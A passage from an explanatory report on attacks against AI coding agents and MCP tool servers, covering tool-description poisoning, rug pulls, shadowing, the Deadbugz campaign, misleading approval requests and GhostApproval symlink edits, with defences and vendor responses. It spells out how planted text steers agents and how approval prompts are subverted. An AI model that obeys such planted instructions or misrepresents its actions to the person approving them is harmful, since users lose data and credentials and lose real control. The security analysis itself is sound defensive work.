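In the company bug tracker example from earlier, suppose a developer opens a shared project whose tool-server list contains an entry named "bug-tracker". The entry's command starts a small program on the developer's computer. The program offers a single tool, described to the model as a keyword search of the team's bug reports. The developer reads the command and approves the server. At the time of approval, the entry, the description and the program are all harmless.

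### A new command under an approved name

In the summer of 2025, Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared in a project's tool-server list. After that, it checked only the entry's name, not whether the command or its arguments had changed. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported this flaw in *CVE-2025-54136* for the security company Check Point, which called it MCPoison.

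Someone who could edit the shared project could therefore keep the name "bug-tracker" and put a different command behind it. When the developer next fetched the team's changes or reopened the project, Cursor would run the new command without asking for approval, because the server's name was already approved. In Check Point's demonstration, the new command gave the researchers remote access to the victim's computer, and Cursor ran it every time the victim opened the project. Reading the original request carefully would not have helped the victim, because the command in it was harmless.

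MCPoison exploits the same tool-server list as CurXecute, but it doesn't require the attacker to mislead a model. According to the advisory text in GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the attacker needs either write access to a branch the victim is working on or some way to write files on the victim's computer. A prompt-injected agent could provide that file access if its harness let it edit the list without asking for approval.

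GitHub scored the flaw 7.2 on Cursor's behalf, while NVD scored it 8.8. The scores differ only because GitHub assumed the attacker needs high privileges and NVD assumed low ones. Either assumption could fit, because an outsider can't write to a company's private project but dozens of employees may be able to. CISA recorded no exploitation in August 2025. In November 2026, the same statistical forecast that covered the Copilot flaw put the chance of this one being exploited within 30 days at about 32%.

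Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now produced a new approval request, and the changed server could not start until the user answered it.

The fix made the approval cover the whole entry, but the program the entry runs can change while the entry stays the same. For example, if the command starts a script stored in the project, someone can rewrite the script without changing the command.

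### Instructions in a tool description

The entry also doesn't contain the tool descriptions, which the server sends only after it has started. *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, showed how an attacker could use these descriptions for "tool poisoning", its name for malicious instructions in a tool description that the model reads but the user usually doesn't see.

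Invariant Labs tested this on Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the agent to read the user's tool-server list and private login key, and to pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. The agent followed them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation prompt hid most of what the agent was about to send.

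That description was malicious from the start, so a user who had read it in full could have rejected the tool. Invariant Labs warned that a server could also begin with a harmless description and replace it with a malicious one after the user had approved the tool. It called this a "rug pull" and compared it to public collections of software packages, where someone can upload a package and add harmful code in a later version.

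Invariant Labs demonstrated such a change the same month, according to *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026). The agent had a trusted connection to WhatsApp and was also connected to a second server with a harmless tool. The second server later changed the tool's description, and the new text led the agent to send the user's chat history to the attacker through the WhatsApp connection.

A tool's description can affect how the agent uses another server's tools because the harness puts all the descriptions into the same input to the model. In another of Invariant Labs' tests, a trusted server offered an email-sending tool, and a malicious one offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

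Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing", and it makes a changed description harder to contain. The agent never has to call the malicious tool, so the record of its actions may list only trusted tools. Even if the developer in the bug-tracker example set the harness to ask before every search and refused every time, a poisoned description would still be in the model's input and could influence how the agent used the developer's email.

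The part of a harness that talks to tool servers is called the client, and few clients look for such text. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested seven clients and found that five did not check the descriptions and other information that servers sent them. The MCP specification doesn't require clients to do so.

### What does MCP require when tools change?

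Under the specification in force since 28 July 2026, the list of tools that a client requests from a server may change from one day to the next (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of the client's other requests. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists the rule about connections as new in this version.

A server can offer to announce changes to its tool list. If it does, it should notify every client that has asked for these announcements. Each list also comes with a suggested time that the client may keep its copy before fetching a new one. These rules help the client keep its list up to date, but they include no instruction to compare the new list with the old one or to ask the user again if a tool has changed.

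*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) draws attention to this gap. A change notice means that the client's copy of the tool list is out of date, and the client can follow the specification by fetching the new descriptions and giving them straight to the model. A malicious server doesn't have to send the notice, since clients may fetch the list again on their own schedule.

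*Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) found that the MCP software kit for Python did not implement the notices, and concluded that a client built with it could not detect a changed description. That conclusion seems too strong, because a client that kept a copy of the approved description could compare it with each new one, whether or not a notice arrived. The lack of this comparison is the more serious problem, since a notice arrives only if the server sends it.

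The specification says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications should show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation of operations. A developer may set aside these "should" rules for a good reason. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview page of the previous version, was stricter and said that applications "must" obtain consent before using any tool, although it also said that the protocol could not enforce this.

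The specification does have a "must" rule about annotations, which are short labels that a server can attach to a tool, for example to mark it as read-only. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that a client might skip confirmation for a read-only tool from a trusted server. They added that an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, and that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed.

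If an attacker took over the bug tracker's server, they could add a tool that deletes reports and label it read-only. A client that had trusted the server since installation and skipped confirmation for read-only tools would let the agent use the new tool without asking the user. The specification does not say when a client should stop trusting a server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a client that offers one-click setup of a local server to show the user the exact command in full and wait for approval before first connecting. It has no matching rule for a server whose tools change later.

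### Microsoft's invoice scenario

In a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described how this gap could affect a company. In its scenario, a finance team's agent answers questions about suppliers' invoices. The agent can look up approved suppliers, read email, and check bank details through an outside company's tool server. The person responsible for the service approves that server for everyday use without a separate security review.

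Later, a developer publishes an update to the outside server. The tool keeps its name and the short summary that users see, but its full description now includes instructions, described as a fraud precaution, to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and include a summary of them with each bank-details check. If the company's setup doesn't require new approval for changed descriptions, the instructions take effect at once. Microsoft calls this "silent re-trust".

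An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, which the analyst has permission to see, and sends a summary to a server the company has approved. The server returns a believable answer and passes the summary to the attacker. Each of the agent's actions is allowed, so the company's default alerts may not trigger.

Microsoft says attackers used this kind of technique against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it names no victim and gives no count. The post is therefore better evidence of how such an attack would work than of how often it happens. Microsoft also says the weakness lies in the trust between the agent and the outside tool, and that the attack exploits no flaw in Copilot itself.

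Its main advice is to treat a tool description like a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and to review changes to either with the same care. It also recommends enabling only the tools an agent needs, requiring human approval for actions such as sharing financial data, and scanning the agent's outgoing data for sensitive information. In the invoice scenario, human approval would help only if the request showed the added summary, while the scan would not depend on anyone noticing the summary.

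### A server that waited for three calls

Six weeks later, Fogel's report for Pillar Security described a real attempt to spread a server whose description changes. On 10 August 2026, a single GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. Pull requests are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, and most of these would have added a tool server to the project's settings. Fogel named the campaign Deadbugz.

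The server offered text formatting and summarising, and at first it did only that. It counted each client's tool calls, and after the third it began to return different tool descriptions. These included instructions for the agent to search the user's computer for login keys and other credentials, and to hide the search from the user. Fogel's team confirmed the change by sending the server harmless text and reading its published source code.

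Because of the delay, a reviewer who connects to the server, reads its descriptions and tries a tool once or twice will find nothing wrong, while a developer who uses it for an afternoon will pass the threshold. The server also appears to break MCP's new rule against changing the list as a side effect of other requests, but someone writing a malicious server can ignore that rule.

GitHub showed none of the 23 pull requests as merged when Fogel reviewed them. The maintainers or the sender had closed 19, and four were still open. Fogel reports no stolen credentials, so the campaign is evidence that someone tried this method in public, but not that it worked.

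Deadbugz also shows that a program's descriptions can change while its code stays the same. The malicious text was in the program from the beginning, so someone who read the source code before connecting could have found it. Checking only that the code was still the approved version would have revealed no change.

### The same description with different behaviour

A server can also change what its tools do without changing their descriptions. Fogel describes a counterfeit package for Postmark, an email service. The package gained users in 2025, and then an update made it secretly copy their outgoing email. As with the image-generation add-on that stole a login key, the harm happened inside the tool, so reading each message before approving it would not have helped.

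*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways a tool can change after approval. The server's owner can add a backdoor to the code, or an attacker can tamper with a package the code depends on. A server can also start sending its traffic to a different address. Small changes over a long period may each look too minor to investigate.

Honest developers also change how their tools behave, which can affect security. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared releases of real tool servers by sending them the same calls. GitHub's server has a tool that creates a repository, a place to store a project's code. If the agent gives only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public, while version 1.4.0 makes it private. If a company went back to version 1.3.0 to avoid a bug, the same call could publish code that was meant to stay private.

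An Azure server from Microsoft differed between releases in a similar way. When the agent left out the setting for public network access, one test release turned access off, while the release before it turned it on. The researchers confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of calls.

In both cases the developers had also changed the tool's description, so a client that compared descriptions could have noticed the change. But two releases of the reference Git server had the same relevant description. The paper concludes that comparing descriptions cannot reveal a change in the code or policy behind them.

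One alternative is to test what the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) sends a tool a fixed set of requests when the user approves it, repeats them later and compares the answers. The study followed tools from 16 servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers in every comparison from day 22 onward, although all the servers still reported their original version numbers. An unchanged version number is therefore weak evidence that a tool still behaves as it did.

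Different answers don't necessarily mean an attack, however. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its answers should change. *ProbeID* suggests looking at the pattern over time, because a malicious update usually appears as a single lasting change, while live data drifts or fluctuates. Comparing answers can also miss an attack. The counterfeit Postmark package could have returned the same confirmation for every message, whether or not it sent the secret copy.

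### What would a fingerprint catch?

Invariant Labs recommended a simpler defence, called pinning. When the user approves something, the harness calculates and stores a fingerprint of it, usually a cryptographic hash, which is a short string computed from a text or file of any length. Changing a single character of the input produces a different string, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly make a different text that produces the same string. Before using the approved item again, the harness recalculates the fingerprint and asks the user for a new approval if it has changed.

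The protection depends on what the fingerprint is calculated from. The table shows the result of each kind of fingerprint for four later changes to the approved bug tracker from the earlier example.

| Change to the bug tracker | Fingerprint of the entry | Fingerprint of the description | Fingerprint of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the command but keeps the name "bug-tracker" | Asks again | Too late, because the command has already run | Asks again only if the command starts different code |
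| The same program begins to send a poisoned description | Misses it | Asks again | Misses it |
| An update makes the local program copy bug reports to an outsider | Misses it | Misses it | Asks again |
| The bug tracker runs on another company's computers, and that company makes the same change | Misses it | Misses it | Unavailable, because the harness can't see the code |

Cursor's fix for MCPoison works like a fingerprint of the configuration entry. It stops a replaced command, but a Deadbugz server could avoid detection by keeping the same entry. A fingerprint of the tool description would reveal Deadbugz the first time the server sent a changed tool list, but it would not reveal the Postmark update if the description stayed the same.

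A fingerprint of the code has to include every package the program depends on, or an attacker can change one of those instead. If the command in an entry names a package without a version, some launchers download the newest release each time. The code can then change while the entry's fingerprint stays the same, so the harness also has to pin the version. For a server on someone else's computers, the user has to trust the operator or limit what the agent can send there.

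The harness has to compare each new tool description with the approved one before the model reads it. Waiting to ask the user until the agent next calls the changed tool would miss shadowing, which works without a call. Fogel recommends storing a fingerprint at approval and requiring a new approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions.

Pinning is still far from standard. *MCP-38* says that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026) tested individual products in September and reports more mixed results. Its test server offered an approved tool and then widened the tool's input schema, the formal list of arguments it accepts, to allow values that the tool had previously rejected. In the bug tracker example, a search might then be able to include the contents of a file.

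A client built with version 1.31.0 of MCP's TypeScript SDK sent a call that only the new schema allowed. The SDK did not compare the new schema with the old one, and it reported the new tool list only to programs that had asked to be notified. For Claude Desktop and Cursor, the researchers relied on documentation, which didn't explain what happens when a tool changes. Cursor's documentation said that its list of allowed tools identifies them by name. MCPoison succeeded because Cursor identified an approved server by name, but it is unclear whether a changed tool would also get through, because this wasn't tested.

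Separate scanners can add a check that the client lacks. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes one called MCP-Scan that inspects tool descriptions and pins trusted tools. *SchemaCaps* tested MCP-Scan 0.4.2 and found that its fingerprint covered only the description, so it gave no warning when only the schema changed. *SchemaCaps* also lists pinning only for versions up to 0.4.5.

### Signed and versioned definitions

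A fingerprint shows that something has changed, but not who changed it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, that would add this information. A tool's provider puts its name, description, schema, version number and required permissions into one definition and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key. A third party who altered the definition could not produce a valid signature without the provider's secret key.

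If the signature fails, the client rejects the tool. If it is valid, the client looks for an earlier approval. It asks the user about a new tool, and asks again if the version number has risen. If the number is the same, it compares the definition's fingerprint with the stored one and asks again if they differ. If the number is lower, Bhatt and colleagues leave it to each client's policy whether to allow the tool, warn the user or block it. The GitHub server is a good reason to at least warn, since its older version made repositories public by default.

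For the bug tracker, a valid signature would show that a new description came from the tracker's usual provider and not from someone who had intercepted the connection. It would not show that the description was safe, because the provider could have turned malicious or an attacker could have stolen its key. Deadbugz's creator could have signed both sets of descriptions. The signature would have added nothing in that case, since the client would still have detected the change by comparing fingerprints.

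The proposal is less effective when a tool's behaviour changes. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that the user has approved. Its provider keeps the version number at 1.0 but later changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. ETDI requires a new signed version for any change in what a tool does, but a dishonest provider can ignore this requirement, and the old definition will still have a valid signature.

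To make hidden changes harder, the definition can include a fingerprint of the service's API contract, which formally describes the requests the service accepts and the replies it gives. Adding a new kind of request would then change the fingerprint and lead to a new approval. The fingerprint might not catch Bhatt and colleagues' example, because the wallpaper tool could accept the same requests and return the same replies while it uploaded documents. Stopping the uploads would require limiting what the program can read and where it can send data.

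### The cost of asking again

Every form of pinning turns some harmless updates into approval requests. *SchemaCaps* found that, for updates to existing tools, pinning the whole definition would have produced 2,004 new requests. Pinning only the input schema would have produced 1,197, because the other 807 (about 40%) came from changes to a description or title alone.

Tool poisoning needs only a changed description. A client that pinned just the schema would have caught the altered text in Microsoft's scenario, or Deadbugz, only if the tool's arguments had also changed. Leaving out descriptions would mean fewer changes to review, and many of those 807 changes were probably corrections or clearer wording, but the client would no longer check the text through which these attacks work.

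*SchemaCaps* proposes a different way to reduce approval requests. Its method asks again only when an update widens what the agent can do with a tool. The developer would be asked again if the bug tracker's search gained an argument for attaching files, but not if it lost an argument. The paper acknowledges that a server can combine a change in behaviour with a narrower schema or a new description, and the method will silently accept the update where full pinning would ask.

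The figures don't show how many approval requests one person would get, because that depends on how many tools they use and how often those tools change. More requests can make people less careful with each one. Refusing an update is also risky, because a pinned version keeps its security flaws until someone approves the new one.

Organisations can move some of this work from individual users to a security team, which reviews each changed definition once for everyone. The team must then decide which tools to recheck. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions in a public directory of MCP servers for 89 days and found that concentrating on tools with a history of changes left too many others unchecked. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text and also rechecking the whole collection periodically. The study measured only the directory's text, which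 can differ from what a live server sends, so a team would still need to fetch the descriptions from the servers themselves.

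## How can an approval request mislead the person who reads it?

When an agent asks to run a command, the approval request usually shows the command and a question, and sometimes a one-line summary. The user has to judge the action from those few lines. An attacker can mislead the user by influencing the text the model writes for the request, or by making the request name one file while the edit changes another. A careful reader may notice misleading text, but can't identify the real file from a request that doesn't mention it.

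### Requests too long to read

*Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, a September 2025 post by the security company Checkmarx, describes how its researchers tried that August to make Claude Code run a command of their choice. In their first attempt, they asked Claude Code to run a routine Git check on every file in a folder, and the name of one file contained a second command. Claude Code copied the name into its Git command without marking it as a name, so the computer ran both commands.

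Anthropic did not accept this as a vulnerability, because Claude Code had shown the user the full command and waited for an answer. It said it would be interested in any method that ran code without an approval request. The researchers decided instead to show that a request could appear and still fail to protect the user.

Checkmarx used a workflow that Anthropic recommended, in which Claude Code reads a GitHub issue and offers a fix. The issue Checkmarx wrote looked like a company's security policy and told the agent to attach a long passage of text to a command. The passage had no effect on what the command did, but it filled the terminal window, so the user saw only the end of the passage and the approval question. The dangerous part of the command had scrolled out of view above. When the user pressed Enter, the command opened the calculator.

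The request contained the whole command, and the researchers could see all of it once they made the window taller. The amount of harmless text around the harmful part misled the user. A harness that prints every character of a command doesn't prevent this, because the model writes the command and the attacker has influenced the model.

Checkmarx then replaced the filler with a more persuasive security report. The visible text now warned of a serious flaw in the user's own code and proposed a repair, which gave developers a reason to approve quickly. Checkmarx says that every developer it tested did so, but it doesn't say how many there were or how it chose them. The result shows that the deception can work on developers, but measuring how often it works would take a controlled study.

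The researchers also addressed the objection that a model would refuse to run anything plainly malicious. They published a software package whose installation script tried to give an outsider control of the computer, and planted text that led Claude Code to install it. The takeover failed only because the test computer lacked a program that the script needed. Even the full command would have looked fairly ordinary in this version, because the harmful instructions were inside the package.

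None of these attacks worked every time. Checkmarx notes that a model may respond differently to the same text each time it runs, so an attacker would do best to plant the text in many places and wait for it to work.

The name "lies-in-the-loop" plays on "human in the loop", a common term for having a person approve what a machine does. Checkmarx demonstrated the attack on Claude Code because the product is well known and has a good reputation for safety. Checkmarx expects the same approach to work on any agent that relies on approval requests.

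### Summaries and formatting

A second post, Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* (December 2025), points out that harmless text can come before the command as well as after it. A user who scrolls up to the start of the request will then find nothing alarming there either, and has to read the whole request to find the command.

Few people will read a long command in full if a summary is available. Claude Code attaches a one-line description to a command, and Checkmarx showed that planted text could change this description. The description is most useful to people who can't easily read a long command, but they are also the least able to notice when it doesn't match the command.

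Checkmarx says it doesn't know how Claude Code produces the description. It recommends that harnesses generate any summary only after the rest of the request is complete, so that the summary can reflect the request's risks. This should help when the original summary came from the attacker's text. But if a model generates the new summary, it has to read the same command, including anything the attacker put there.

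In the December post, Checkmarx also found that Copilot Chat did not properly neutralise Markdown, the typed marks that chat programs often use to produce headings, bold text and boxes of code. If a harness puts an outsider's text into a request without neutralising those marks, the outsider may be able to change the request's layout.

Copilot Chat, though, turned the marks into formatting only after the user had approved or skipped the command. Until then, the request showed them as plain characters inside a code box, and the user could see the real command. The researchers had also typed the text into the chat themselves, so they didn't show that a planted file or web page could cause the same effect. Checkmarx concluded that the fault added no risk to the approval decision.

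If a product made this mistake before the user answered, an attacker might be able to make a harmless command look like the one awaiting approval. Checkmarx guesses that such a product already exists or will exist, but names none.

Better design could make some of these tricks harder. Checkmarx suggests that harnesses limit the length of requests. A long job would then have to be split into several shorter requests, each easier to read, although the user would have more of them to answer. Checkmarx also suggests that harnesses pass a command to the operating system separately from its arguments (the file names and options that go with it). Text hidden in an argument then can't turn into a second command, which would have stopped the file-name attack.

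Checkmarx also recommends a clear visual boundary around the request. In Claude Code, which runs in a terminal, only a thin line separated the request from the rest of the screen, while Copilot Chat's request stood out more. But richer displays can introduce faults of their own. Copilot Chat's fault depended on the display interpreting Markdown, which a plain terminal doesn't do.

Checkmarx also suggests an automatic check that compares the description with the command before the user sees either. The check could block legitimate work by mistake, and if it uses a language model, planted text could mislead that model too. Checkmarx reports no tests of how much any of its suggestions help. It thinks a sandbox might be the best protection but doubts that a coding agent could be useful inside a strict one.

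Planted text can also broaden the permission an agent requests. In *From Approval to Abuse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that content in a repository led Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to request overly broad allow rules in 58 of 100 test cases. They did not test whether people would approve these requests.

### A file name that leads somewhere else

Another kind of deception needs no misleading wording. *GhostApproval*, which the cloud security company Wiz published on 8 July 2026, describes tests of six coding agents: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. All six could be led to change a file outside the project while appearing to edit one inside it.

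The attack depends on symbolic links. A symbolic link is a small file that stores the location of another file. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the other file, and anything the program writes goes there. Developers use links for ordinary purposes, such as making one file available in two places. Git can store links as part of a project, so a user who downloads the project also downloads its links.

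In Wiz's demonstration, an attacker's project contained a link with the name of a settings file, but the link led to the file that lists which keys may log in to the user's computer without a password. In the README, the attacker instructed the agent to add a line to the "settings", and that line was the attacker's key. The user only had to ask the agent to set up the project or follow the README.

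The Hacker News points out that the attacker can then log in only if the computer runs a remote-login service they can reach. Wiz also tested a link to the terminal's start-up file. This attack needs no such service, because the computer runs the attacker's text the next time the user opens a terminal.

This attack requires very little of the model compared with the GitHub issue that Checkmarx planted. Adding a line to a settings file is a normal part of setting up a project, and here the user has asked the agent to follow the README's instructions. A model trained to refuse suspicious instructions might not classify these as suspicious. The harness can more easily catch the problem because it can resolve the path, which means using the operating system to find where a link leads.

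A harness that doesn't resolve the path makes two mistakes. It treats the edit as local because the link is inside the project folder, and it shows the link's name in the approval request instead of its target. Wiz matches these to two entries in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, one for following links unsafely and one for an interface that misrepresents critical information. Programmers have known about the first for decades. Wiz considers the second the more important discovery, because the approval request is supposed to catch dangerous edits that other checks miss.

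### Which products asked, and when?

Only three of the six products showed the user a request with the wrong name and then waited for the answer. The other three changed the file first or never asked.

| Product | What the user saw | When the file changed | Position when Wiz published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request to edit the link's name | After approval | Anthropic had rejected the report, but current versions gave a warning |
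| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | After approval | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A request that showed the link's path | After approval | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "undo" option | Before the user could respond | Fixed in version 1.69.0 of its language server |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "reject" buttons | Before the user could respond | No fix announced |
| Augment | No request | Without approval | No fix announced |

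If Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity had shown the real destination, users would have had a fair chance to refuse. A developer who expects to change a project's settings has good reason to reject a request to edit the computer's list of login keys.

A correct name would not have protected users of Amazon Q or Windsurf in the same way, because the edit had already happened by the time they saw the name. Copilot's "keep" button had the same defect in 2025, as did Cursor's handling of its tool-server list. An "undo" button offers little protection when the edit adds a login key, because the attacker may be able to connect as soon as the agent saves the file. Undoing the edit might still remove the key in time, but a user who sees what looks like a change to a harmless settings file has no reason to hurry.

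Augment had the weakest protection. It followed links when reading and writing files without asking for approval. In one test, Wiz made a link to a file of fake Amazon cloud credentials outside the project, then asked the agent whether the project contained any such credentials. The agent opened the file and displayed its contents in the chat.

In several tests, the model had noticed the link. Amazon Q's model identified it in its reasoning and wrote to the file anyway. Claude Code described the supposed project file in its reasoning as a link to Claude's own settings, but asked the user only whether to edit `project_settings.json`. Wiz also quotes an agent recognising a terminal configuration file, but attributes the same sentence to both Claude Code and Augment, so one attribution may be a mistake. The example of Claude's settings doesn't depend on that quotation.

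The agent's own output therefore contained the relevant information, but that information never reached the person making the decision. Having a harness resolve the path is safer than relying on the model to report it, because a harness can do so every time, while a model may overlook a link on another run or, as Checkmarx showed, write what an attacker wants into the request.

An approved edit of this kind is also hard to find afterwards, because developers often review an agent's work with Git, which lists only changes to the project. The Hacker News therefore advises anyone who has used an agent on an unfamiliar project to check when their login keys, terminal start-up file and agent settings last changed.

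There was no sign in July that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack, but hostile projects aimed at coding agents do exist. The Hacker News reports that in June 2026 a worm called Miasma added agent configuration files to a Microsoft Azure repository, so that the worm's code ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response.

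### The fixes

Wiz reported the problem to the six companies between 12 February and 5 March 2026. Google released its fix on 22 May and Amazon on 27 May, each about twelve weeks after Wiz's report. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz's praise for Google's response deserves slightly less weight. But Wiz did rate the flaw in Google's Antigravity "critical", its highest severity rating, as it did the flaws in Cursor, Augment and Windsurf.

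According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026), Amazon's language server, a background program that the editor uses, did not check symbolic links, so a write could land outside the folder the user had trusted. The flaw's severity score is 8.5 under CVSS 4.0 and 7.8 under the older version 3. Most users received the fix automatically.

Wiz and the official record describe Cursor's flaw, CVE-2026-50549, differently. In Wiz's account, Cursor showed an edit under the link's name and the user clicked "accept". MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) says that Cursor resolved paths before writing, to confirm that the file was inside the project. If it couldn't resolve a path, it used the original one and wrote the file without approval. By that description, no request misled the user, because Cursor didn't show one.

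The severity score, 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, fits the CVE record better than it fits Wiz's demonstration, because it describes an attack that requires no action from the victim. The record classifies the flaw only as unsafe link following and doesn't mention the interface. The most likely explanation is that Cursor combined two reports. According to The Hacker News, Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and Cato AI Labs, another research team, which had found link problems in Cursor. Both accounts give version 3.0 as the fix, but someone who read only the CVE record would not learn that Cursor's approval requests had named the wrong file.

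Augment acknowledged Wiz's report in February and had announced no fix by July. It has since added some protection. Its command-line agent has required approval before saving to sensitive locations since 30 July, according to Augment Code's *Auggie CLI 0.34.0 Release Notes* (2026). Its VS Code and JetBrains extensions began on 14 September to prompt the user before the agent opens files that look sensitive, such as private keys and files with "secret" in the name, according to Augment Code's *What's New* (2026).

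These changes address the complaint that Augment never asked for approval. They would stop Wiz's attack only if Augment follows a symbolic link to its target before deciding whether a file is sensitive, because the link's name can look harmless. Augment doesn't say in its notes whether it does this, and it lists no fix for symbolic links among its changes up to 1 December 2026. The company also rebuilt its command-line agent in November, so a test of the summer version would not be enough to establish how the current one behaves.

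Windsurf's case is harder to follow because the product has changed its name and its agent. Its owner, Cognition, acknowledged Wiz's report on 23 June, almost four months after receiving it. By then, Windsurf had become Devin Desktop, according to Cognition's *Devin Desktop FAQ*. In *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop*, Cognition introduced a new agent, Devin Local, to succeed Cascade. The trade site Business Tech Navigator reports that Cascade was retired on 1 July, a week before Wiz published.

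Wiz tested a version of Windsurf from before this change, so its result doesn't show whether Devin Local follows links in the same way. Published details are mixed on when Devin Local writes to files. Cognition's release notes (2026) indicate that at least some edits now await the user's approval. But Releasebot's *Devin Desktop Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's notes, says that the editor's display for reviewing changes is off by default and that agent edits go directly into files. The two statements may concern different modes. Until someone repeats Wiz's test on the new agent, The Hacker News's July advice against use on untrusted projects seems sensible for both products.

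### Who is responsible when the user says yes?

Anthropic considered both reported attacks outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a company intends its product to withstand. It told Checkmarx, which had reported the overlong approval request, that users must review every request carefully, "including scrolling up to see the entire prompt". It told Wiz that the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and had then approved the edit.

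Microsoft took a similar view of the formatting fault in Copilot Chat. Checkmarx reported it on 15 October 2025, and Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. Microsoft said the attack required several unusual steps by the user, didn't work reliably and came with warnings. It also cited workspace trust, which assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. It did pass the report to its engineers so they could consider making the behaviour clearer.

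The argument behind these replies is reasonable. A person who trusts a hostile project is at risk even without an agent, because running the project's own tests can run the attacker's code. No approval step can protect someone who agrees to everything, and a company that treated every regretted approval as a flaw in its product would have no clear limit on what counts as a flaw. Checkmarx says it can see Anthropic's point of view and calls the company's replies consistent and clear.

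Wiz argues that consent requires accurate information. If the request names a project file but the edit changes the list of login keys, the user has agreed to something that didn't happen. Wiz calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty", though it says it has no definitive answer on how far a tool should protect its users. It also notes that Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it.

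Anthropic's appeal to careful review has some force in the case of Checkmarx's overlong request, because the user could have found the dangerous command by reading everything. How much force depends on whether people can realistically keep up that level of care. The appeal is weaker for GhostApproval, where a user could have read every word of the request and still been misled. They would have had to inspect the project for links before answering, which a program can do better. The Hacker News similarly says that blaming the user puts the burden on the person least able to notice the switch.

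A user's decision to trust a workspace doesn't clearly cover either attack. In Checkmarx's attack, the planted text came from a GitHub issue, outside the trusted folder. Wiz's attack used a link inside the folder to change a file outside it, and a user who agrees that a project's contents are safe hasn't obviously agreed to let it change files elsewhere on their computer.

Microsoft's decision is the easiest to defend on the facts, because the formatting changed only after the user had answered. But Microsoft's argument about workspace trust would also apply if the formatting had changed before the user answered, and the user could then have approved a command they never saw.

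Companies have not always been consistent about who is responsible. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (26 May 2026) reported a related attack on six command-line agents, in which the user approved what looked like an ordinary file copy. Google declined the report, describing the attack as users attacking themselves, within days of fixing the flaw Wiz had found in Antigravity. OpenAI called the attack theoretical and noted that the user approves the copy. Cursor also declined the report, but only because someone else had already reported the underlying flaw.

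Claude Code's history is disputed because the product changed after a report from Wiz was rejected. Wiz submitted the report on 14 February 2026 and lists version 2.1.42 as affected. It says that versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic declined to comment when Wiz asked whether the report had led to the change.

On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that the earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. It also said that an internal review had led it to add the symbolic-link warning for edits, which shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz added this statement to its post but still lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

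Neither company explains how both statements can be right. The warning may have existed but not appeared for the link Wiz tested, or it may have appeared outside the question Wiz quotes. Wiz might also have recorded the wrong version number. If Anthropic's date is correct, the company had already decided that users needed this information when it told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model.

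The warning covered only edits made with Claude Code's own editing tools. Adversa AI found that when the agent asked to copy a file with a terminal command, version 2.1.128 still didn't show where the copy would really go. Adversa AI credits version 2.1.129 with removing the deception its attack relied on, but its table of results shows remaining problems. For one of the project's configuration files, the new warning still named the link instead of the real file. For a private login key outside the project, the main question gave no warning, and the key's folder appeared only in a second option that offered to allow permanent access to it.

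## Is the approved action always the one that runs?

In GhostApproval, the request named the wrong file. A harness can also show the right action, receive the user's approval and then run something else. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) reports a test with simulated payments in which an administrator approved 20 units for an approved vendor, and the software then paid 2,000 units to a destination the attacker chose. The request was complete and accurate, so the administrator could not have prevented the switch by reading it more carefully.

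### What has to match?

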